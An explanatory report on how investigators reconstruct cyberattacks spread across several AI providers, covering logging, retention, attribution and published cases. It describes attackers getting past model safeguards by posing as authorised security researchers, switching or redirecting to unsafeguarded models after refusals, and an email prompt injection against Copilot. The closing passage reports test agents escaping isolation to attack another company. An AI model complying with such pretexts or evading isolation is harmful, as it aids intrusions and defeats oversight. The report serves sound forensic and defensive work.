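# Reconstructing an attack chain spread across several AI providers in different jurisdictions

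## What is an attack chain spread across AI providers, and what does reconstructing one require?

An attack chain is the ordered series of steps in a cyberattack, from choosing a target to using or selling what the attacker took. Investigators have long reconstructed these chains from the records of victims, hosting firms and internet companies. Attackers now hand part of the work to large language models, so investigators can also look for records from AI providers. These companies run models on their own or rented servers, give others access to them, and often keep what the attacker typed and what the model answered.

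Some attackers use more than one AI provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the company was increasingly banning actors who appeared to use several models, and a 2026 update with the same title added that they may switch models at different points in their workflow. Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that this leaves investigators with "just a glimpse" of how an actor uses any one model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Reconstructing the attack means combining these partial views. If it succeeds, it ends in attribution, the reasoned judgement of which machine, person or organisation was behind the attack.

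Public reports of AI-assisted attacks often don't show which AI company to ask for information. The online tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had collected 289 such reports by 17 November 2026, and only 119 named the model. The investigators in the other 170 cases may have known more than they published.

### An invented case

Suppose an operator in country A subscribes to a US provider's coding agent, a program that runs the commands a model proposes and returns the results to the model until the task is complete. The operator uses it to break into the network of an engineering firm in country B and copy several thousand files. To avoid weeks of reading, the operator uploads the files to a European provider's model and asks it to pick out contracts, identity documents and salary lists. Finally, the operator rents a server from a hosting company in country C and installs an open-weight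 model, which anyone can download and run without its developer. That model writes the extortion messages to the firm's directors.

The evidence now lies under five legal systems, and no company has more than part of it.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| US provider | The operator's instructions, the model's proposed commands, the results the agent sent back, the account and its network addresses | What became of the files afterwards |
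| European provider | A large batch of business documents, a request to sort them, another account | How the user came by the documents |
| Hosting company in country C | Who rented the server, how they paid, how much traffic it carried | What the model wrote, unless someone examines the disk |
| Developer of the open-weight model | At most, a download | Any use of the model |
| The firm in country B | Logins, connections, outgoing data, the extortion messages | Which models the attacker used, if any |

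The European provider's fragment is the least likely to raise alarm, because sorting documents is ordinary office work. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text or modifying code, that are innocent or abusive depending on context the provider may not have.

The victim, by contrast, knows that a crime took place but can only guess at the tools. When attackers broke into the German web host Mittwald in 2026, its managing director inferred AI use from the company's logs, in which some steps followed each other within seconds. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reported that Mittwald offered no other evidence. Conventional scripts also work faster than people, so speed alone is weak evidence of AI use.

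The extortion stage has no AI provider, because the operator runs the model. Attackers have only partly moved to running models locally. The security writer Bruce Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) that they would do so within a year and that providers would lose sight of them, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that relied on its hosted Claude models as late as August 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) noted that China's strategy for what it terms "cyber special operations" emphasises locally deployed open-weight models. It is therefore realistic to plan for a chain with some stages on hosted models and others on the attacker's own server.

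The operator's own machine may hold more evidence than any company does. Coding agents write a session history, called a local agent log, to the computer they run on. Cisco Talos' *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026) drew on a large collection of such files that attackers had left behind, from tools including Claude Code and Cursor. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) recounts how researchers documented a breach of nine Mexican government agencies from material on the attacker's servers. Investigators cannot count on such a find, but it can spare them a lot of correspondence with providers.

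### The path of a request

Between the operator and the model, a request can pass through several companies' systems, and any of them may log it.

It starts in an application. If the application is a coding agent, it starts a local agent log that the user controls. Claude Code keeps its transcripts in plain text for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, and the user can change the period.

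The application usually presents an API key, a secret string that lets software use a model and charges the use to an account. The key identifies the account but not who is using it. Attackers steal keys for this reason, and because somebody else then pays. Anthropic describes a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, its traffic mixed with that of the keys' rightful owners. If the operator in country A had done the same, the US provider's records would lead investigators to an innocent customer, whose own systems might show how the key leaked and who took it.

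Some requests go through a reseller relay, an intermediary that passes many customers' requests to a provider through accounts or keys it controls. The provider logs the relay's account and address, so only the relay can tell its customers apart, and only if it keeps records. The relay also may not send requests to the provider it claims to use. One group that Anthropic investigated sold cheap access to Claude but forwarded its customers' requests to a different model without telling them, so a customer who answered an investigator honestly would have named the wrong provider.

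Cloud platforms make it harder to determine who holds the log. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from many developers through a single AWS account, and two separate records may exist there, one of which belongs to the customer. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that customers can record every request and response in their own storage, but that this logging is off by default. An attacker using their own AWS account has no reason to turn it on. If the attacker has hijacked a company's account, however, the company may have turned logging on long before, and would then hold the attacker's prompts.

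AWS itself may hold the other record. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it retains all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and for most OpenAI models only the traffic that its classifiers flag. It does not share this material with the models' developers. An investigator who knows only that the attacker used Claude could therefore ask Anthropic for the log and be told, truthfully, that it has none. The same inquiry might succeed if the attacker used Microsoft's Foundry platform, because requests made there go to Anthropic's own infrastructure. To find the log, investigators need to know which platform the attacker used as well as which model.

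The path ends at the provider log, the record of requests and responses on the provider's servers, which may also be empty. Under a zero data retention agreement, a provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. AWS offers a comparable setting on Bedrock, in which it writes no request or response to durable storage. However, if a session is flagged for a policy violation, Anthropic may keep the session's inputs and outputs for up to two years even under such an agreement, according to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*.

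### What a record contains, and who can get it

Content is what the user typed and what the model generated. Metadata records who made the request, when, from where and with which model. Subscriber data is the name, contact and payment details attached to the account.

A single log entry can contain both content and metadata. In AWS's published format for customer logs, an entry includes the text of the request and response, which is content, and the time, account number, cloud region, model and identity the software used to make the call, which are metadata. The format has no field for the caller's network address, so an investigator would have to look for that elsewhere. The customer's name and payment card are in the account file instead, and a provider may have these even if it stored no prompts.

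Keeping, preserving and handing over a record are different things, though people often confuse them. A provider keeps a record when it routinely stores it for some period before deleting it. It preserves a record when, after a preservation request, it exempts the record from deletion while investigators seek legal authority to see it. It hands over a record when it gives investigators a copy, typically because a legally binding demand called a production order requires it to. If the provider is in another country, investigators may need mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state asks another to obtain evidence for it.

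Preservation only gives police time to seek access to the data. The police in country B could have the European provider preserve the sorting session and still be unable to read it. If the provider never stored the session, or deleted it the day before the request came in, they can't obtain it with a later order.

### Four jobs of reconstruction

Investigators have to establish what happened in each session, put the sessions in order, show that they belong to one operation, and tie the operation to a person. Each task requires different evidence, and investigators can succeed at three of them and fail at the fourth.

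To establish what happened in a session, investigators mostly need its content. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what a full activity log would contain for every model in a system: the prompts, any outside material the model received (such as a web page), its reasoning traces, its answers and its actions. The paper recommends that developers store all this by default, with timestamps and identifiers for the session, model and user. It focuses mainly on agents that malfunction or fall for planted instructions, and it proposes anonymised user identifiers, which are better suited to finding causes than to identifying a culprit. It also deals with several models inside one system, whereas the models in the invented case belong to unconnected companies.

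Even a complete provider log is good evidence of what the model received and produced, but much weaker evidence of what happened at the firm. OpenAI wrote that it could not independently verify anything one malware developer did off its platform. In a phishing case, it saw the operators use ChatGPT to research automation with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but could not confirm whether they went ahead. A model's report that it has copied a database may also be wrong. To reconstruct the break-in, investigators would want both the US provider's log and the firm's own logs, so they could match commands in one to connections in the other.

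Ordering the sessions depends on timestamps, which are metadata, and timestamps from different companies have to be aligned first. Clocks drift, one company may record local time and another universal time, and one may stamp the arrival of a request and another the end of the answer. An agent can run many commands in a minute, so an error of a few seconds can put them in the wrong order. Investigators can infer some of the order without timestamps, since the operator must have copied the firm's files before sorting them. But they can't infer, for instance, whether the operator set up the server in country C before or after the break-in, which could matter a great deal to a court deciding whether the extortion was planned from the start.

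To show that sessions belong together, investigators look for linking signals, which are features such as a server address or file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) that appear in two sets of records and suggest a common user. Some signals are much stronger than others. If the US provider's log and the European provider's log both contain the firm's internal file names, coincidence is very unlikely, because few outsiders had those files. A match on only the address of a busy relay is weak evidence. In one of OpenAI's cases, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which is a strong link. In another, accounts from two influence operations had posted the same images of the Philippine president, but OpenAI judged this insufficient to connect the operations conclusively.

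A strong link can still mislead, because thieves sell what they steal, and the person who sorted the firm's files may not be the person who took them. Reconstruction is also harder because neither provider can search the other's log. OpenAI acknowledged that it connected one influence operation to an actor it had banned the year before only because Anthropic had published a detailed account of the operation.

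Tying the operation to a person requires evidence that may have nothing to do with AI, such as subscriber data, payment records, the IP addresses used to log in, or a seized laptop. Prompts alone rarely identify someone. Cisco Talos recovered one attacker's instruction files for a coding agent, which included working notes in French, and concluded with medium confidence that the operator was a French speaker, a description that fits hundreds of millions of people. Subscriber data can contain a name, but the name may be false or belong to someone whose API key the attacker stole. Attributing the operation to an organisation requires still more evidence, since a known individual may be working for an employer, for a government or independently.

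### Grounds for a ban and proof for a court

Providers already do much of this work for their own purposes. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators review suspicious activity, work out who is behind it "where the evidence allows", and ban the accounts. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations.

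A provider can ban an account without knowing whose it is, as long as it is reasonably sure the account broke the rules. OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose activity resembled that of North Korean groups, while stating that it could not attribute the activity itself. That seems right, because a customer banned by mistake loses access to a service, and the company can restore it.

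A criminal court has to decide whether a particular person did a particular thing, in many countries beyond reasonable doubt. The defence may challenge every link, asking who exported a log, whether anyone could have altered it, whether the server's clock was right, and who else had the key. To answer, prosecutors need the original records, someone who can explain how the company's systems produced them, and an unbroken account of who has handled them since.

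A provider's published threat report can help other investigators decide where to look, but it usually gives conclusions without the logs behind them. According to Check Point Research, independent researchers disputed Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure of a Chinese-linked espionage campaign, which included no technical indicators that outsiders could check. Defence counsel would have at least as much reason to dispute a report that lacked such evidence.

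The US provider in the hypothetical case might ban the operator after reading one afternoon's prompts. A prosecutor in country B would need those prompts in a form the court accepts, along with the European provider's session, the rental records from country C, and evidence that a particular person was at the keyboard in country A.

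## What do known attacks that used several AI providers show?

Only a few published cases describe one actor using several AI providers in enough detail to follow the work from one model to the next. In the two most detailed cases, researchers obtained the attacker's own files. AI providers investigated other cases, and their accounts contain much less about what happened on a competitor's model.

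### The breach of nine Mexican agencies

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone broke into several Mexican government bodies, including the federal tax authority and Mexico City's civil registry. The Israeli company Gambit Security found the breach while testing new ways to hunt for intruders, according to VentureBeat. Gambit outlined the case on 24 February and published a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science.

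Gambit found 34 sessions on the attacker's servers, containing 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands. That is about five commands per prompt, so an investigator who had only the prompts would know little about what happened on the agencies' machines.

The attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code for most of the intrusion and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data, according to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*. The roles overlapped, however, as VentureBeat reported that the attacker also asked ChatGPT for advice on moving through the networks when Claude stalled. According to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, said that ChatGPT had told the operator, in thousands of reports, which internal systems to attack next and which credentials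 to use.

If Simpson is right, the stages formed a loop in which Claude's commands produced data, OpenAI's model turned the data into a list of targets, and the operator could take the list back to Claude. An investigator who assumed that sorting comes after stealing, as in the invented case above, would get the order wrong. Press reports also name both GPT-4.1 and ChatGPT for OpenAI's part. Anyone requesting records would want to know which one the operator used, because API calls and the ChatGPT website may involve different accounts.

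Basic facts remain unsettled even with all this material. Gambit's first account listed ten agencies and a financial institution, but its April report listed nine agencies. Check Point describes a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group. Nobody has publicly named a suspect. The stolen data reportedly included 195 million identities with tax records. Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so that figure presumably includes companies, dead people or duplicates.

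Two of the reported victims, the tax authority and the national electoral institute, deny that a breach took place, according to SC Media. Their logs could help settle the matter if they are intact. SC Media reports that Claude flagged prompts asking it to delete logs and command history, and that the attacker got around this by claiming to do authorised security research. If any of those deletions succeeded, the copies on the attacker's servers may be the best surviving record of what happened inside the agencies.

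Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned all the accounts involved. Particle.news' *Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said it had disabled accounts. These statements are useful corroboration because each company could check the claims against records that Gambit did not have. But as reported, they don't include what either company's logs contained, when each company first noticed the activity, or whether the two compared findings.

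### Two people in one session history

The other very full record came from a hijacked server. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how in June 2026 a friend of the research group found an intruder using their server to attack other organisations. The friend downloaded the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine.

The directory contained full installations of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with local agent logs from more than 1,000 sessions. The logs included the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' internal reasoning and any policy violations. Other files documented breaches of at least 14 companies. The researchers had so much material that they used Claude to write a program to sort it, although Claude's safeguards blocked some of the work.

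Claude did most of the attacking, and OpenAI's Codex had a smaller part in research, reviewing reports and assessing compromised machines, according to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*. Because the attacker described everything as an authorised security test, the Codex sessions might have looked like a consultant's routine report work. The attacker asked Claude to estimate how much ransom the stolen data would bring, presenting the request as "cyber security research". Claude ranked the companies by projected dollar amount in a report titled "Goldmine".

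Across all these sessions, Codex recorded one policy violation and Claude nine. The providers may have had other means of detection that leave no trace on the user's machine. But the low count illustrates the risk of storing only flagged traffic, as AWS does for most OpenAI models. A provider that did so would have kept roughly one session in a hundred if its classifiers had been about as lenient as the models.

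File dates in the Claude directory showed the researchers that the installation had been in use for months before the server was compromised. When they put the sessions in order, they found that the early ones belonged to a software developer who had been designing websites on a machine rented from Hetzner, a German hosting company. An attacker broke into that machine on 2 February 2026 and, on 16 February, copied the entire Claude server to a machine at Vultr, a US hosting company. OALABS could date these events because the attacker had used Claude in the compromise, and the agent had logged it.

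One session history therefore held the work of both a victim and a suspect. This matters for attribution because, according to HEAL Security, the attacker also made the mistake of using Claude to write résumés and job applications, which exposed real names. TechRadar adds that the researchers found many pieces of evidence about the attacker's identity and location.

A résumé is an unusually good lead, but one found in a shared history could just as easily have been the developer's. An investigator who didn't notice the copying might have sent the police to the home of the developer, whom the attacker had stolen from. Even when investigators separate the sessions correctly, they need more than a résumé to show that the person it describes typed the attack prompts. HEAL Security reports that the attacker copied login tokens along with the history. If the developer's tokens still worked, Anthropic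 would have logged the attacker's requests under the developer's account.

The record also stops before the end of the attack chain. TechRadar reports that the researchers found no sign of the attacker selling the data or extorting the companies. The attacker may never have made money from the data, or may have sold it in a private chat with no agent involved. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an operator who typed vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest, so it is quite plausible that the attacker failed to find buyers.

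The evidence would also be harder to use in court. The friend copied the directory and then cleaned the server, which was a sensible way to stop an attack in progress, but it left investigators with a private person's copy and no original to compare it with.

### What one provider can learn about another

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes a case that the company investigated from its own side. The actor targeted people's money rather than their networks, but divided the work among AI providers more clearly than the actors in either breach did. The actor, which Anthropic labels GTG-15001, was a China-based app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people.

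Claude wrote the personas' messages, about 2.36 million in those two weeks. The studio also recruited real people to make the apps convincing, for example by appearing on live video calls. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for these workers to send, scored the attractiveness of faces and moderated photos and voices. An image-editing model produced the profile pictures.

None of these jobs looks like fraud on its own. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic concluded that no single exchange showed the deception or the charges to users. The image-editing company would have had even less reason for suspicion, since people edit portraits all the time. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found more generally that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe by itself (*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations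 of Safe Models*).

Anthropic doesn't explain how it discovered what the other models were doing. It probably found out because the studio also used Claude to build the apps, so code and documentation describing the whole system may have passed through Anthropic's servers. The company passed the relevant details to the other providers and worked with other AI labs to disrupt the operation. It didn't publish their names or anything they found in their own logs. One stage is therefore well documented in public, but outsiders know the other two only through Anthropic's description.

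A second case in the same report supports this explanation. A platform gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and its developers set it up to send a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse. The virologists' requests went through a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic couldn't see their content. But the developers programmed with Claude through other accounts, and Claude wrote much of the code that redirected the requests. Anthropic could therefore see how the platform redirected them, but not how the competitor's model answered. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected labs and with governments, but the operator regained access within days.

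A consultant used Claude to design a telephone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic could describe the design in detail, but banning the account did not affect the deployed system, and no AI provider had a log of its use.

This kind of visibility depends on the actor using one provider's model to build the connection to another provider. If the studio had written its apps without Claude, Anthropic might have seen only a large volume of flirtatious messages.

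Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes UNC5673, a group linked to China that has targeted governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia. The group used publicly available software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so Google knows that at least three companies may hold records of its activity. Google does not connect any of the pooled accounts to a particular break-in or specify which model did which job. The case is therefore good evidence that the group had access to several providers, but weak evidence that it spread an attack chain across them.

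One operation can also create leads at several providers at once. Gambit studied a credential thief it calls Zerofot, who built a scanning tool with both Codex and Claude Code. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026, the operation collected 2,975 working keys and credentials from 1,742 victims' machines, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*. OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore have records of the sessions in which the thief built the tool, and of any later sessions in which somebody used the stolen keys. Anyone could have bought those keys, so those later sessions would not necessarily lead back to Zerofot.

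### Gaps in recovered logs

The Mexican and OALABS finds were unusually complete. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, published a collection that covers many more actors and gives a better idea of what investigators can expect. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed this material online.

One of the more useful sets of files came from a Spanish-speaking operator who was attacking small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The operator built a persistent agent with its own memory and written instructions. When the first model refused some requests, the operator switched to one without safeguards, which continued the work. In at least one case the agent then copied an application's database of more than 1,300 users. Cisco Talos could trace the switch because the agent's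 files covered both models. If the first model was hosted, its provider would have seen some refused requests but not the theft.

Talos had the instruction files, tools, logs and stolen data of the French-speaking credential thief mentioned earlier, but no transcript of the conversations with the model. From the instructions and the output, the researchers could reconstruct how the operation was meant to work and estimate that it had collected information from 54 targets. They could not tell how the operator had used the model in any particular break-in.

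Talos had conversations from the servers of a Turkish-speaking operator who installed cryptocurrency miners on other people's computers. The conversations concerned general administration, and none directly connected AI with the mining software. The evidence that the scheme worked came from records unrelated to AI. A log from the mining software recorded up to 582 connected machines, and the mining pool's logs showed payments to the operator's wallet.

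Local agent logs also may not show whether anything illegal took place. Talos examined 64 sessions from a Portuguese-speaking operator in Brazil who tested the security of shops and health-care sites. The operator worked partly on a test environment and supplied a report attributed to a security company, which suggests that they were a real consultant. But the operator also had the model try passwords against shared infrastructure, after acknowledging that the infrastructure didn't belong to the target. The log recorded around 1.9 million password attempts on one site, none successful. Finding out whether the operator had permission for any of this would require the contracts and the site owners' accounts.

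In another set of sessions, Talos could confirm that a model had written a series of misleading marketing emails, but not that anyone had sent them. Confirming that they were sent would require the mail server's records or evidence from the recipients.

### Which attackers leave logs

The fullest of these reconstructions all came from files that attackers had failed to protect. Researchers can only study the logs they find, and they won't find those of an attacker who deletes session histories or keeps the agent on a machine that nobody else can reach. The published cases therefore don't show what share of attacks would leave such a record, or that local agent logs are generally the best way to trace an attacker. They probably also make recovery look easier than it is.

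The known cases are biased towards careless attackers, but some of these are skilled. OALABS's intruder seems to have been both careless and unskilled. But Talos also found advanced users in its collection, and Anthropic describes an affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who ran an automated credential search across ten servers while exposing the address of one of them.

The choice of tool also affects what researchers find. Unlike a coding agent's session, a conversation on a chatbot's website is normally stored only in the user's account with the provider. An attacker who ran Claude Code on a rented server and asked ChatGPT for advice in a browser might leave a detailed local record of the Claude Code session but almost none of the ChatGPT conversation. Researchers who examined the server could easily conclude that the attacker had used only one provider.

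Providers find a different set of attackers, because they investigate accounts whose behaviour attracts attention, whether or not the operator has left files exposed. Anthropic itself detected the Chinese-linked espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. Its 2026 report describes another suspected state group, which it links to Russia, whose agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. A group that careful is less likely to leave a working directory on someone else's server, so provider logs may be the only AI records of its attacks that investigators can get.

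Better reconstructions may also exist unpublished. Providers have legal and privacy reasons to keep customers' conversations out of public reports. Anthropic worked with other labs on the dating-app case, and they may have matched their records in private. Without a published example, outsiders can't judge how often such matching succeeds or how many wrong matches it produces.

The two main cases would have been much harder to reconstruct if the attackers had not made mistakes. Without the recovered servers, investigators of the Mexican breach might have had only banned accounts at two companies and government agencies that denied having been attacked. In the other case, without the friend's server, 14 companies might each have investigated a separate break-in. To link the accounts, somebody at Anthropic or OpenAI would first have had to suspect that an account at the other company belonged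 to the same person.

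## Which logs would each provider need to keep?

When attackers don't leave their own files behind, investigators depend on what each company recorded at the time. A useful record of one request to a model needs eight kinds of information. The table lists the question each kind answers and a sample entry from the invented case. The US provider's system writes this entry when the coding agent is about to copy the engineering firm's files.

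| Field | Question it answers | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Times of request and answer, from a synchronised clock | When did this happen, and in what order? | 14 September 2026, 02:17:08.412 to 02:17:11.906 UTC; clock accurate to 10 milliseconds |
| Request and session identifiers | Which exchange is this, and what came before it? | Request r-88213 in session s-4071, following r-88212 |
| Account and key identifiers | Whose account paid, and which API key did the software present? | Account a-5512, key k-03 |
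| Source address and client details | Where did the request come from, and from what software? | 203.0.113.24, port 51544; coding agent version 2.4 on Linux |
| Exact model and system-prompt version | Which system answered, and under what standing instructions? | Model build of 2 September; system prompt version 118 |
| Prompt and output, or their hashes | What did the user ask for, and what came back? | Prompt: "Copy the project folders to our server." Output: one sentence and a proposed command |
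| Tool calls with arguments and results | What did the agent try to do, and did it work? | New call c-19: copy folder "Projects". Result of earlier call c-18: folder holds 4,212 files |
| Safety flags and actions taken | What did the provider notice, and what did it do? | Flag: possible unauthorised access. Action: queued for review |

The entry contains the result of an earlier command because a coding agent returns each result with its next request. The US provider would therefore need request r-88214 to learn whether the copying succeeded, and would never find out if the operator closed the agent before it sent that request. Investigators also need an identifier for each command so they can match it to its result when an agent runs several at once. The examples in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft list of field names for software that calls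 AI models, include such identifiers.

The log should contain an identifier for the API key but not the key itself, because a log of working keys would be worth stealing. The source address should include the port number, since mobile operators often put many customers behind one public address and may need the port to tell them apart.

Providers need to log both the model name the user requested and the name of the model that answered, which OpenTelemetry lists separately. A request for "gpt-4", for example, may go to a dated version of that model. OpenTelemetry warns that its provider-name field may not name the actual provider, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format but run other companies' models. An investigator who relied on that field alone could contact the wrong company.

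An operator on trial for the break-in might argue that the agent went beyond its orders. To answer that, prosecutors would need the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before the user's own, as well as what the operator typed.

The US provider most needs to keep tool calls, because they record the intrusion command by command. The European provider most needs to keep the uploaded files, or at least a separate hash of each one, because they connect an ordinary sorting job to a theft. The operator runs the model at the extortion stage, and the software may write logs there, but only if the operator allows it.

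### What investigators should get, and what the public gets

The minimum record mostly covers what Ezell and colleagues call activity logs. They also want developers to keep system documentation and information about tools. A log entry citing system prompt version 118 is of little use if the provider no longer has that version, so they recommend a change log for every new model version, covering its training and the software around it. In severe cases, they would have developers give investigators access to the same version of the model to rerun the incident.

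For tools, they recommend logging what the agent attempted, what it got back, any errors, and how it gained access, for example with the user's credentials. In the invented case, the firm could learn from the access record whose password the attacker had.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report contain the exact model version, non-sensitive settings and a redacted log, while the company keeps the complete log and gives it to investigators on request. That seems sensible for an attack across several providers, because even a redacted report could show police in country B that the full log is worth requesting.

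Public incident databases contain much less than this. Two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, take their cases from news articles. They are useful for counting incidents and spotting trends but don't include activity logs, system details or information about tools.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem using EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had failed. They couldn't tell whether the model had not distinguished the hidden commands from the user's, or had distinguished them and followed them anyway. These faults need different fixes, and telling them apart requires the prompts and the model's reasoning.

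Developers' records are far more detailed, but each developer's records cover only its own systems. In the paper's comparison, only mandatory reporting to governments provides detailed evidence from across developers, and it is still emerging. The paper also notes that no dedicated, secure system exists for passing such logs between organisations.

### Three levels of logging

Full logs are the most useful to investigators but also the most intrusive for everyone else. A provider could instead keep only metadata, or metadata with hashes of the content.

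| Level | What an investigator could prove in the invented case | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | One account sent hundreds of requests during the break-in; another uploaded a large amount of text the next day | What either account asked for |
| Metadata with content hashes | Also, that an exact copy of a particular file or prompt passed through an account | Anything about text of which the investigator has no exact copy |
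| Full content | Also, what the operator asked for, which commands the model proposed and what results the agent sent back | Whether those results were true, and who was typing |

Metadata alone can be strong evidence linking an account to an attack. If the US provider's request times matched connections in the firm's logs several hundred times in one night, a court would find it hard to believe that the matches were a coincidence. But the provider couldn't show from metadata alone that the account holder had asked for a break-in, and a security consultant testing the firm's systems with its permission might produce the same pattern.

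A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 always gives the same 64 characters for the same input, and nobody has a practical way to recover an unknown text from its fingerprint. Any change to the input scrambles the whole result, so the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A hash is therefore very good for checking that two copies are identical, but useless for recognising a copy with a one-character edit.

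Files often change for innocent reasons. The European provider might convert a PDF to plain text before the model reads it. A hash of the converted text would not match the firm's hash of the original PDF. A hash of the entire prompt, including the operator's typed instruction, would not match any of the firm's files. Hashing each upload separately, exactly as it arrived, avoids both problems, but the hashes still won't match if the operator's software altered the file before uploading it.

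Hashes also protect privacy less than they appear to, because anyone who can guess a short text can hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Hashed phone numbers are easy to recover this way. A provider can prevent this by mixing a secret value into the text before hashing it, but then only someone with the secret can check for a match, which makes it harder for companies to compare hashes with each other.

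Hashes become much more useful when someone finds the attacker's own files, as Gambit did in the Mexican case. A provider that stored only hashes of the prompts it received could still confirm that recovered copies were genuine, as long as the local agent log preserved the exact text the agent sent.

The logging level could therefore sensibly depend on the type of service. The engineering firm still has its documents, so separate file hashes kept by the European provider could supply most of the evidence that the provider had them. The commands in the US provider's log may exist nowhere else, in which case hashes of them would prove almost nothing.

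Good logging practice can also remove evidence. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* advises companies that run agents to strip personal information from logs before storing them. This helps protect customers, but it also removes the names and email addresses that the firm would recognise in a stolen salary list. A provider that hashed each file before redacting it would keep at least one way to identify the file.

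### Protecting logs against later changes

Even a complete log is weak evidence if an employee or an intruder could have changed it unnoticed. The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets new entries be added but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted. AWS recommends a setting in its storage service that locks records this way for a fixed period.

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable wherever the log is stored. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash, so that hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁), where H is the hash function and eₙ is the nth entry. If someone edits entry 500 in a log of 1,000, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one used to compute the hash of entry 501. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute every hash from entry 500 onwards.

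A computer can recompute every later hash in a fraction of a second after an entry is changed, so a hash chain alone offers little protection against someone who controls the whole log. To make such changes detectable, the provider can regularly send its latest hash to an independent organisation, for example every hour, and receive a signed receipt with the time. If anyone later rewrites entries from before that time, the chain will no longer produce the hash on the receipt. The organisation receives only the hash, so it never sees any prompts.

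Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose receipts of this kind and argue for keeping records in a store separate from the agent. They write that an agent that keeps its own records can produce useful data but can't by itself give an outsider proof that will stand up to later denial. A similar point applies to providers, which may be liable for what their logs reveal.

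If a provider stores prompts outside the log and includes only their hashes in the log's hash chain, it can delete each prompt when its retention period ends without breaking the chain. The Agent Audit Trail, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), combines hash chains with hashed inputs and outputs.

None of these methods can correct an entry that was wrong when it was recorded. If the provider's clock was four minutes slow, the chain will preserve the wrong time. The methods also can't reveal an event that the system never recorded.

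Once a log leaves the company, the record of who has handled it, known as the chain of custody, must have no gaps. The employee who exports the US provider's log should record the time, the search used to select entries and a hash of the exported file, and each recipient should check that hash. The search should be recorded because the defence may ask what the export left out. The OALABS researchers' friend could have hashed the intruder's directory when copying it. Others could then have checked that nobody changed the copy afterwards, though not that it was complete.

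*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes recording an agent's session in a signed file that remains useful as evidence when it changes hands. The file would hold prompts, answers, tool calls and, where available, reasoning. The signature would show which key signed the file and that nobody had altered it since, but investigators would still need to establish who controlled the key.

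### A test with almost full access

An investigation at OpenAI is a rare published test of how much of an attack investigators can reconstruct, even with very good access. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Agents that it had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

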